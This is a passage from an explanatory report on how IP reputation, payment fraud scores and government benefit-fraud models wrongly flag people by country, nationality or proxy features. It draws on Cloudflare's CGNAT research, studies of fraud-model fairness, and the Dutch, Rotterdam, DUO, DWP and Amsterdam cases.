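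The team built a set of known examples from several sources. Some came from traceroutes run from more than 9,000 volunteer-hosted devices. A traceroute lists the machines a message passes through, and a private or specially reserved address in the middle of the route suggests a second layer of translation. Other examples came from public records in which providers had named their machines with abbreviations such as "cgn". For VPNs and proxies, the team consulted public directories and subscribed to several services to see which addresses it was given. A talk by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, gives the totals as 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing.

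The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the three apart, reasoning that a crowd differs from a single busy machine in the variety of its traffic as well as the volume. The classifier uses the number of kinds of browser and encryption software behind an address, the number of different sites visited, the distribution of port numbers and the variation in connection delays. It also uses the same features measured across the surrounding block of 256 addresses. These mattered most, because providers tend to assign whole blocks to CGNAT while VPN addresses are more scattered. The classifier was 98% accurate on test addresses from blocks not used in training, and 96% accurate on separate data from a mobile provider and a list of proxies. Most errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as CGNAT.

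With the addresses sorted, the team compared how Cloudflare's systems and its customers had treated them:

| | CGNAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| Relative frequency of rate limiting | 3 | 1 |

Websites limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as unshared ones, even though the mean share of requests that looked automated was lower for CGNAT addresses. The median share was about the same for both types. The means differ because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, which is unlikely for an address shared by hundreds of people. People behind CGNAT therefore look no worse than others, but the lower mean does not show that they behave better.

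The near-identical medians support Giotsas and Fayed's conclusion that Cloudflare's own bot score, which weighs many features of each request, is resilient to the bias. The gap arose in the rate limits and firewall rules that Cloudflare's customers apply, probably because many people's legitimate requests add up at a shared address. Cloudflare planned in 2021 to give its bot model data on which addresses many people share, which may help explain the score's resilience.

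According to the talk, CGNAT addresses also send proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, so the threefold figure does not necessarily mean that a single request from a CGNAT address is three times as likely to be refused. But when a site limits a CGNAT address, it may slow down or lock out hundreds of people at once, which a count of addresses does not show. The researchers do not report rate limiting by country. They infer the regional harm because much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia depends on CGNAT, and African CGNAT addresses appear to have the most users each. The bot shares come from Cloudflare's model and are not confirmed cases of abuse.

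The study covers websites in general and does not measure AI accounts. An AI company may well do better, because most of its users log in and it can count requests by account. It is not publicly known whether AI companies do this when they judge suspicious addresses. The student in Dhaka may be at most risk when signing up, because the account has no history yet to weigh against the address.

### VPNs, Tor and censorship

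Nino's Dutch address looks risky for a different reason. A client chose it for her, but she may share it with people who picked a VPN to hide. The problem is extreme on Tor, a free network that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, because websites receive only the address of the last computer, called the exit.

Website owners have reason to worry about these addresses. In 2015 Akamai reported that requests from Tor exits were much more likely to be malicious, and recommended heavily scrutinising or blocking them. Such blocking also affects ordinary Tor users. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2016 study by Khattak and colleagues, which estimated that at least 1.3 million internet addresses refused web connections from Tor exits but accepted them from elsewhere. On average, 3.6% of the 1,000 most popular websites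 blocked Tor users.

Tor and VPNs are both widely used to protect privacy and get around censorship, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). Cloudflare cites a count by the advocacy group Freedom House, which found that 40 of 70 countries examined blocked websites in some form. In such a country, a VPN may be the only way to read the news or reach a foreign service, and the more people who need one, the weaker VPN use is as evidence of abuse. Suppose 60% of abusers everywhere use a VPN. VPN use is then six times as common among abusers as among legitimate users in a country where 10% of legitimate users have one, but only 1.2 times as common where censorship has raised that share to 50%. A fixed weight for VPNs therefore has the same flaw as the fixed weight for prompt language in the invented service.

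Some services treat any data-centre address as a likely bot, which can also be a mistake. Hsu and colleagues found that cloud providers send 12% to 14% of the traffic from heavily shared IPv4 addresses. About 81% of that cloud traffic came from addresses showing several kinds of browser or app, which suggests that people were using them through VPNs and company gateways.

### Websites that block whole countries

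The crudest form of IP reputation assigns one reputation to a whole country. If a site blocks every visitor from Ghana to prevent fraud, it wrongly blocks all legitimate Ghanaian visitors except those with a VPN, which determined fraudsters can also get.

Afroz and colleagues took up the question after a colleague staying in Ghana found that various websites would not serve her. PayPal asked her to confirm her identity with a code sent to a phone in the United States, and a dating site stated that it blocked all traffic from Africa. In May 2018 the researchers tried 7,081 web pages from 16 connections around the world. They counted a site only if it always loaded in the United States and always failed in the same way from the region, then checked by hand and traced the route to see who was doing the blocking. They found that 14 sites, many of them Indian, were themselves blocking Pakistan,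 and 13 were blocking the African locations. These numbers are small, and the method deliberately undercounts. In website owners' forums and other online discussions, the researchers found that fear of fraud and the cost of serving distant users both played a part, but they could not establish the reason for most sites.

In the same year, *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) reported the first wide-scale measurement of websites that deny access by country, and attributed many of the blocks to legal requirements or other business reasons. More recent work has focused on sanctions. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) draws on a study of Cuba that tested the 10,000 most popular domains, and describes websites that voluntarily block risky countries because sanctions are hard to apply to digital services. Such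 blocks deny Cubans access, but usually not because anyone suspected misuse. Network measurements alone rarely show why a website blocked access, so none of these counts can be used as a rate of wrongful flags.

### Recognising shared addresses, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to identify addresses that many people share and judge them differently. In 2021 Cloudflare announced that it would raise rate limits for these addresses, but only conservatively, to keep abusers from bypassing the limits. Four years later its researchers still found the threefold gap. Perhaps the increase was too small, or it was never applied to many customers' rules.

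Internet providers could help websites account for shared addresses by declaring how many customers share them. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard format for this. If a provider publishes that 4,000 customers share a block of 256 addresses, a website can work out that each address serves about 16 customers and raise its limit to match. Providers can sign the published file to prove that it comes from whoever holds the addresses, but a signature doesn't prove that the number is right. Hsu and colleagues doubt whether the format will be widely adopted.

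Every such allowance also lets abusers do more. In the earlier example, the site would have to raise its limit from 60 requests a minute to more than 100 to accommodate 500 ordinary users. If it chose 200 to allow for busy hours, a single abuser behind that address could send nearly 200 requests a minute at night, when the others are asleep. How much this matters depends on the attack. Ramanathan and colleagues advise operators trying to survive a flood of traffic to block listed addresses even if innocent people suffer. For spam, they suggest greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily rejects a message from a suspicious sender and accepts it if the sender tries again.

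A service with logins can do better by judging the account or session and giving the address little weight. The student in Dhaka would then be judged only on her own requests. But an abuser who opens 20 accounts gets 20 separate allowances, and the shared address may be the clearest sign that the accounts belong together. Anthropic uses shared addresses as one of the links to trace such networks. Behind CGNAT, though, 20 accounts at one address may belong to one person or to 20 strangers with the same mobile provider. A company that stops treating the address as a link will miss some networks unless shared payment methods or similar behaviour reveal them.

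## Payment details and commercial fraud scores

A payment card usually belongs to one person, so it can help a company tell users apart when 500 strangers share one IP address. But card signals also vary by country, and honest people trigger them for ordinary reasons.

Many online sellers buy their fraud detection from other firms. M Y and colleagues list products from Amazon, Microsoft, ThreatMetrix and Forter. These can analyse hundreds of features of a payment, including the amount, time, merchant and IP address location, and return a score, usually from 0 to 100. The seller can then decline payments that score above a threshold or ask the customer for further proof of identity.

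### Honest reasons for a suspicious card

The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and therefore the card's country, and often show whether the card is prepaid. The seller can ask the bank whether the billing address the customer typed matches the one on file, and can compare the card's country with those of the phone number and IP address.

These checks make sense because a thief who buys stolen card numbers is often in a different country from the cardholder and may not know the cardholder's address. Prepaid and virtual cards are easy to throw away. A bank or an app can create a virtual card number in seconds, so one person can open many accounts without using the same number twice.

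Nino fails several of these checks without doing anything wrong. Her card is Georgian, her phone number is Polish, and her IP address on working days is Dutch. Many migrants keep the bank account they had before they moved, at least until they have the papers to open a new one. Travellers have the same mismatch temporarily. Banks in some countries don't support address checks, and a badly written rule may treat the missing result as a wrong address.

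Where few local cards work abroad, people find other ways to pay. The student in Dhaka might borrow a card from a cousin in London or buy a virtual card from a reseller. In the payment data, the cousin's card looks like a stolen one, and the reseller's card looks like the ones serial fraudsters use.

### Fraud rates and false declines by country

Cross-border payments are riskier. The Central Bank of Cyprus found card fraud about 24 times as likely in cross-border payments as in domestic ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported in December 2025 that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

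Both figures describe payments that cross a border, so they don't show that customers in some countries are less honest. Part of the difference may come from strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. European law generally requires it, but sellers elsewhere often don't use it. In Cyprus, fraud affected 0.006% of card payments with this authentication and 0.018% of those without it. That threefold difference is too small to explain a 24-fold gap by itself, though the comparison is rough because banks may skip authentication for payments they already consider safe. The central bank also blames differences in regulation and poor cooperation between payment companies. To the extent that missing authentication is the cause, a seller could ask for authentication instead of penalising the card's country.

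Even with a 24-fold difference in fraud rates, almost all cross-border payments are legitimate. If 0.005% of domestic payments are fraudulent, the cross-border rate is 0.12%, and a seller who declined every cross-border payment would reject about 830 legitimate ones for each fraudulent one.

There seem to be no public figures on how often sellers or banks wrongly decline payments from each country. The closest substitute is Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a merchant survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud in 37 countries. Drawing on that report, Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* claims that false positives continue to rise even though fraud has fallen for two years in a row. This claim is weak evidence even about the overall trend, because Visa sells fraud prevention to these merchants and a merchant seldom learns whether a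 customer it turned away was honest.

### A separate threshold for each country

M Y and colleagues measured errors by country in a company's real payments, which is unusual. To reduce the differences they found, they gave each country its own threshold. Their method calculates each country's error rates at a range of thresholds, such as every hundredth from 0.6 to 0.9. It rules out a threshold for a country if the country's false positive rate at that threshold is more than two standard deviations above the average across countries. It then picks the remaining threshold with the best balance of false positives and misses for each country, and repeats the process until every country is within the limit. The researchers applied this procedure to both false positive rates and miss rates.

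The new thresholds considerably narrowed the gaps in both kinds of error. M Y and colleagues show this in charts but give no figure for how much detection fell as a result. After the adjustment, the country with the most transactions had a false positive rate of 0.09%, compared with 0.1% for all the others, but the miss rates were still 25% and 35%. The older method of Hardt and colleagues brought the miss rates closer together, at 28% and 31%, but its false positive rates were about ten times as high.

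The standard is loose because it allows more variation when the countries' rates vary more. If half of the countries had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other half had 2%, the average would be 1.05% and the standard deviation 0.95 percentage points. Every country would pass, despite a twentyfold difference. The rates for countries with few transactions are also uncertain. The country with the fewest has at least 10,000, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 legitimate payments would produce only about ten false positives.

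The model does not use country as an input, in keeping with the American legal doctrine against treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Giving each country its own threshold is in some tension with this, because the seller may decline one payment and accept another with the same score because they come from different countries. Setting thresholds by currency instead would not avoid the issue, since M Y and colleagues found that this also evened out differences between countries.

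### Age gaps under a 5% ceiling

Most of the other studies group people by age, probably because few datasets include nationality. Several come from Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, and use the European bank applications described earlier. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) produced a public, artificial version of this data. They added noise to the real records, trained a generative model on them, and used it to create six datasets of a million applications each. The datasets include age, income and employment status but not nationality, and the bank offered the product only to residents of one country. Researchers still use these datasets and group applicants the same way; *Fair for a few* (2025), for example, divides them at age 50.

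Banks limit how many honest applicants they turn away, because wrongly flagged customers may leave. The Feedzai studies therefore set the threshold so that 5% of all legitimate applicants are wrongly flagged, and compare how much fraud each model catches. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on each dataset with no fairness requirement. The models that caught the most fraud in the base dataset were more than three times as likely to flag legitimate applicants over 50 as legitimate younger ones. Older people make up 23% of the applicants, so an overall rate of 5% would mean flagging roughly 3% of legitimate younger applicants and 11% of legitimate older ones.

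The older group also had twice the fraud rate, 1.8% compared with 0.9%. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters may prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants face more suspicion because of criminals who may be of any age. The same could happen to honest cardholders from a country whose stolen card numbers are cheap or plentiful, even if the thieves live elsewhere.

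But the fraud rate alone does not determine the size of the gap. In another artificial dataset, one group's fraud rate was about five times the other's. Jesus and colleagues had expected the models to be more unequal than they were with a twofold difference, but they were about the same.

Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, tried to close the age gap during training, using the bank's real applications. They started from gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. In simplified form, FairGBM minimises:

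prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' false positive rates)

Training increases λ for as long as the gap persists, so the penalty for leaving the gap in place keeps growing. A small change in someone's score usually doesn't change the yes-or-no decision, so training can't use the false positive rate to determine how to adjust the scores. FairGBM therefore replaces that rate, when fitting the trees, with the average of log(1 + eˢ) over a group's legitimate applicants, where s is an applicant's score. This average falls smoothly as the scores fall.

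The table gives average results on later applications that the models had not seen. A fairness score of 100% means equal false positive rates for the two age groups.

| Method | Fairness score | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient boosting | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Reweighting, random search | 84.6% | 37.4% |
| Reweighting, grid search | 98.4% | 23.7% |

FairGBM's apparent gains in both fairness and detection are partly due to how the researchers chose the models. They gave detection three quarters of the weight and fairness one quarter, so the ordinary models in the table are not the ones that caught the most fraud. The ordinary model that caught the most had a fairness score of only about 33%. But when Cruz and colleagues gave detection 95% of the weight, FairGBM was still fairer, and the difference in fraud caught was not statistically significant. The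 grid search came closer to equal false positive rates, but it caught little more than a third as much fraud as FairGBM. A company that says fairness would ruin its detection may therefore have tried only an unsuitable method.

Changing the training data can also improve fairness. In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) used real account applications and the same 5% ceiling. They removed or gave less weight to records that made an applicant's age group easy to guess or added little information about fraud. Fairness rose by up to 40 percentage points, while detection fell by less than one point. They measured fairness separately by false positive rates, miss rates and flag rates, and found large gains with little loss of detection on each measure.

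### Two continents in a simulation

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) come closer to addressing region. They use a simulator that draws on a database of real transactions to compare card customers from two unnamed continents. A software agent handles up to 1,000 payments in a simulated week and decides whether to ask each customer for a second proof of identity, but asking too often drives customers away. The agent gains a point for each successful genuine payment and loses one for each fraud it misses or payment a customer abandons.

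Cimpean and colleagues trained some agents only to earn points and others only to equalise false positive rates. Among the results they list, the accumulated gap in false positive rates ranged from about 10 to 60 for the agents trained for points, and from about 10 to 20 for those trained for equal rates. The agents trained for equal rates earned about 130 fewer points on average, in a setting where the best agent earned 906. The researchers also trained agents for both points and other kinds of fairness, such as equal flag rates, and describe the overall loss of points as minor. The points combine fraud with lost sales, so they don't show how much detection was lost.

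The simulation is a poor guide to real payments. The researchers raised fraud to about 10% of transactions, hundreds of times the rates in Cyprus, to have enough cases from both continents. The fraud shares they give for the two continents, 44% and 73%, are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 10%. A customer's continent can also change during a trip, so the groups reflect where people pay from, not their nationality.

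### Equal false positive rates or equal flag rates

Jesus and colleagues prefer equal false positive rates because a flag does serious harm by leading the bank to refuse an account, although EU law treats access to a basic one as a right. M Y and colleagues reject equal flag rates because true fraud rates differ by country, so matching the flag rates would either let through a lot of fraud or decline many genuine customers. Suppose 0.1% of payments from country A and 1% of payments from country B are fraudulent, and in both countries the seller catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly declines 0.1% of the honest payments. Out of 10,000 payments from each country, the seller declines about 17 from A and 80 from B. If it declined only 17 from B, at least 83 of the 100 fraudulent payments there would go through.

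The choice of which rate to equalise matters much less under the 5% ceiling. If the two groups have fraud rates of 0.9% and 1.8%, and the system catches 65% of fraud in both, a 5% false positive rate in each group produces flag rates of 5.5% and 6.1%. Most flags are false in both groups, so equalising false positive rates nearly equalises flag rates.

If fraud is more common in country B than in country A, honest customers in country B tend to receive higher fraud scores. To keep false positive rates equal, the seller usually has to set a higher threshold for declining payments from country B. It will then accept some payments from country B that it would decline from country A at the same estimated risk. The seller loses money on the extra fraud, and more cardholders have to dispute payments they never made.

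A false positive rate also doesn't measure how well a system protects a group from fraud. In their 2022 experiments, Pombal and colleagues gave one artificial group a higher fraud rate. That group had more false positives but fewer missed fraud cases, so which group looked disadvantaged depended on the measure. When fraudsters in one group were instead harder to distinguish from honest applicants, that group had more of both errors. In that case, equalising only the false positive rates would not reduce the number of missed fraud cases and might increase it.

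The case for equal flag rates is stronger when the action is mild. Cimpean and colleagues want each continent to face a similar share of requests for proof of identity, to spread the burden evenly. That is reasonable if a request takes ten seconds to answer. Equal rates would be a bad rule for bans, because a company might have to ban innocent people in one group to match the rate in another.

### Chargebacks and AI accounts

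Payment companies learn about many of the fraudulent payments they fail to catch, because cardholders who find a payment they did not make can complain to their bank, which may take the money back from the seller. The seller learns from this reversal, called a chargeback, that the payment was probably fraudulent. Chargebacks are an imperfect record of fraud, because some people dispute payments they did make and others never check their statements.

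A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, so false positives are much harder to confirm. The bank in the Feedzai studies mostly avoided this problem because it turned away few people before learning how their accounts turned out, so it had outcomes for most of the people a new model would flag. But the data exclude those it did turn away, some of them under money-laundering rules that could affect some nationalities more than others. An AI company could collect similar evidence only by leaving some suspicious accounts open, which is hard to justify if the suspicion concerns weapons or child abuse.

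AI companies receive chargebacks too, but a chargeback shows that someone paid with a stolen card, not that they misused the model. A scammer can also pay with their own card. Cimpean and colleagues note that unflagged fraud is discovered only through random checks or customers' reports. The target of a phishing email usually can't tell which AI model wrote it or whose account was used.

Payment fraud models can make more errors for some countries than for others, but that doesn't show how large the gap is at an AI company. Nino's Georgian card is weak evidence that she stole it and weaker evidence that she would use Claude to write phishing emails. No AI company has disclosed how much a commercial fraud score counts towards a misuse decision. If a company does use such a score, chargebacks can help it check whether the score detects stolen cards, but not whether it detects misuse.

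## Nationality and language in government fraud detection

Benefit agencies know more about claimants than an online seller usually knows about a cardholder. They hold names, addresses and often nationality, and they can visit homes to check claims. They are also subject to oversight by regulators and auditors, and to freedom of information laws, which have let outsiders examine how the agencies score foreigners for fraud.

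### A nationality field in the risk model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection regulator. The tax office, which runs the scheme, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits. One of its tools was a risk classification model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

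The regulator found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, although second nationality does not affect whether a parent qualifies. It used nationality data to look for organised fraud. It also used whether an applicant was Dutch as an input to the risk model. The regulator concluded that these uses were unnecessary and discriminatory. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax office should have deleted its unlawfully held data in 2014, but it still had records of 1.4 million dual nationals four years later.

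Here nationality entered the score directly. Two parents with the same income and the same childcare could receive different scores because only one had a Dutch passport. A foreign parent may need lawful residence to qualify, but most foreign residents can prove it. The requirement is a reason to check residence status, but it does not justify treating all foreign parents as riskier.

The regulator could reach its verdict without measuring how often the model was wrong, and no false positive rate by nationality seems to have been published. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found managers had told tax office staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. Deleting the nationality field would not have changed those instructions, and without the model's error rates it is hard to say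 how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the staff.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in early 2021. That November, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). In December, the responsible state secretary told parliament in a *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that he had already accepted the regulator's conclusions. A second fine in 2022, of €3.7 million, was for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways, according to DutchNews (2022). The list often contained wrong details, so officials labelled innocent people as fraudsters.

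Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms illegal. The tax office calls that exaggerated, because the regulator only questioned in its letter whether the algorithms complied with the law.

### Dutch fluency as a risk factor in Rotterdam

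Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them each year. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked recipients with a model it built with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, the model turned 315 inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, caseworkers' subjective assessments and language skills.

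Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its training data and its user manuals, and reconstructed how it scored people. They report that scores rose for people who were not fluent in Dutch, as well as for women, parents, young people and those struggling to find work.

The language input would raise the scores of many immigrants even if nobody had entered their nationality. Poor Dutch may predict incorrect payments because a recipient who can't read an official letter may fail to report a change in income without intending fraud. If so, the model was partly finding people who misunderstood the rules, and a translated letter might have prevented more errors than an investigation. Officials may also have investigated people with poor Dutch more often in the past. The model learned from those investigations, so it could have repeated the officials' choices through the feedback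 loop described earlier.

The reconstruction shows how each input changed the score, but calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing which highly ranked people had followed the rules. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city later investigated whether information such as language skills could make the score indirectly reflect nationality or origin. According to its register entry, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the city could not rule this out and stopped developing an improved model.

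### Student grants without a nationality field

Dutch students who lived away from home used to receive about €200 a month more than those who lived with their parents. DUO, the student finance agency, used an algorithm to help find students who had only pretended to move out. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff then decided which addresses to visit.

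According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the data protection regulator found that these criteria were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

When journalists questioned the checks in 2023, a DUO spokesman said the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on that basis (DutchNews, 2023). This accurately described the inputs, but students with a migration background usually lived closer to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Staff also considered whether a student lived in a student house. They treated living with a brother or an aunt as a possible sign of fraud, although such students were entitled to the larger grant (DutchNews, 2024). A lawyer for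 several accused students pointed out that living with relatives in this way is more common among ethnic minorities.

Suppose a 17-year-old on a vocational course moves in with her aunt, three streets from her parents. Her course, her age and the short distance all raise her score, and staff then notice that she doesn't live in a student house. Her move produced two of these four signals, much as one VPN connection did for Nino's colleague in Warsaw.

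The education minister suspended the algorithm and hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate. PwC concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the government apologised in March 2024. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) also calls the system discriminatory and notes that it was more likely to flag vocational students and racialised groups.

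Investigators at first had no firm figures on the students' origins and relied on surnames and personal impressions. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied data on migration background. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that inspectors had visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the risk of fraud was low. If "low risk" refers to the algorithm's rating, the score can't easily explain the whole difference, and staff probably added to it when they chose whom to visit.

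These findings cover how often inspectors visited each group, which is close to a flag rate. They do not include the share of honest students in each group whom inspectors visited, or the share whom DUO wrongly punished. They show that an agency can leave out nationality and still produce a skew large enough for a minister to apologise, and that human selection after scoring may not correct it.

### The British model for benefit advances

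Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people with low incomes, takes several weeks to arrive after a first claim. New claimants can ask for an advance of up to their estimated first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has scored these requests with a machine learning model. When the model rates a request as high risk, a member of staff reviews it and approves or declines the payment.

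The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal DWP analysis from February 2024. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* notes that redactions hid how nationalities differed. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias after a parliamentary committee criticised it for doing too little to understand the effects of machine learning.

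It did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups and how often those referrals were correct. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same rate.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
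| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The referral ratios compare flag rates, and the ratios in the last column compare precision. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. The difference in precision was not statistically significant.

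DWP does not give false positive rates, but these two ratios can be used to estimate how they compare between the two groups. Suppose the model refers 1% of requests from UK nationals and 20% of those referrals are correct. Out of 10,000 requests, it refers 100, of which 80 are legitimate requests. Applying DWP's ratios to 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals gives 227 referrals, of which 183 are legitimate requests. If fraud is rare in both groups, a legitimate claimant who is a non-UK national is therefore about 2.3 times as likely to be referred as one who is a UK national. Changing the assumed 1% does not change this figure, and assuming that fewer than 20% of referrals are correct hardly changes it.

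Precision, the share of referrals that were correct, probably isn't much higher than 20%. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. It also found fraud 2.9 times as often in referred requests as in a random sample. If fraud makes up about the same share of requests as of money paid, at most 22% of referrals were correct. But the estimate of total fraud is uncertain. DWP's most senior civil servant admits in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances.

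The gap appears to come from proxies. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reviewed classified information from DWP for its August 2026 report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*. It accepts that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and concludes that the EU citizens it protects face no greater risk of disadvantage from the model. The absence of a nationality field can't establish that conclusion, because non-UK nationals received 2.27 times as many referrals even though the model had no such field. That figure covers all foreign nationals, so the ratio for EU citizens could be higher or lower.

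DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a higher referral rate for foreigners does not necessarily mean that they commit more fraud. The bank fraud studies raised the same possibility for older applicants.

Someone who favors calibrated scores could accept the nationality result, since a referral was about equally likely to be correct in both groups. DWP was less comfortable with it. It treats a result as good when referrals and precision move in the same direction, and it promised to retrain the model because they did not for non-UK nationals and some older groups. This is an odd test, since DWP counts it as a good outcome that claimants who reported an illness received fewer referrals and that those referrals were only about half as likely to be correct. Honest claimants can learn little from the test about their own risk.

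The assessment also leaves out ethnicity. Too few of the referred claimants had answered DWP's equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the department said it could analyse. It did not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it.

### The defence that people decide

DWP concludes that there is minimal concern about discrimination, mainly because a member of staff makes every decision. Staff don't see the risk score or know whether a request came from the model. They also receive a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk, so they can't assume that everything they review is suspicious. These safeguards are a serious response to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, which Computer Weekly noted the earlier analysis had left out.

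The safeguards work only after the model has referred someone. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes non-UK nationals and older claimants as "over referred" and more likely to have to provide extra evidence. DWP counters that the typical delay is short, with staff approving referred requests a median of one day later than the model would have let them through. Some people waited longer, and the figure covers only approved requests.

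The model's measured accuracy also depends on human decisions, because DWP counts a referral as correct when staff decline the payment. If reviewers wrongly decline more requests from foreigners, those mistakes make the model appear more accurate for that group. The near-equal precision is therefore reassuring only if reviewers judge both groups equally well. Hiding the score from reviewers does not guarantee this, because they review all the relevant information about a claimant, which may include nationality.

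Schofield said the model had directly led to around 7,000 declined requests and saved less than £5 million over three years. Other controls have prevented much more fraud. Foreign claimants therefore bear an unequal burden for a fairly small direct saving. The model may also deter fraudsters, but these figures would not include that effect.

In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. DWP gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply does not cover the advances model, which refers requests to staff for review. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department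 was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had already obtained internal analyses of DWP's pilot tools, and its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that those tools also showed disparities, including by nationality.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model from the start. Its system, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might contain mistakes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of investigations, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months analysing the project. The city gave the journalists unusual help by running their tests on its confidential data and returning the totals.

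The model calculated a score from 15 features and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. None of the features was nationality, gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies for these. They chose a type of model that let them see how each feature affected the score.

The training data came from past investigations, so it could carry over caseworkers' prejudices, and the city conceded that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Applications with that label were also far too common in the data. They made up more than half of it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

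The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently. Lighthouse Reports published the figures behind all but the last row of this table, and the miss rates are calculated from those figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
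| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% |

Among applicants whose applications were fine, those without Dutch citizenship were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right, and the model missed more of the Dutch applications that needed investigation. The underlying rates imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the data deserved investigation, which is much too high for ordinary applicants.

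The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had shown less bias overall, and they appeared to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

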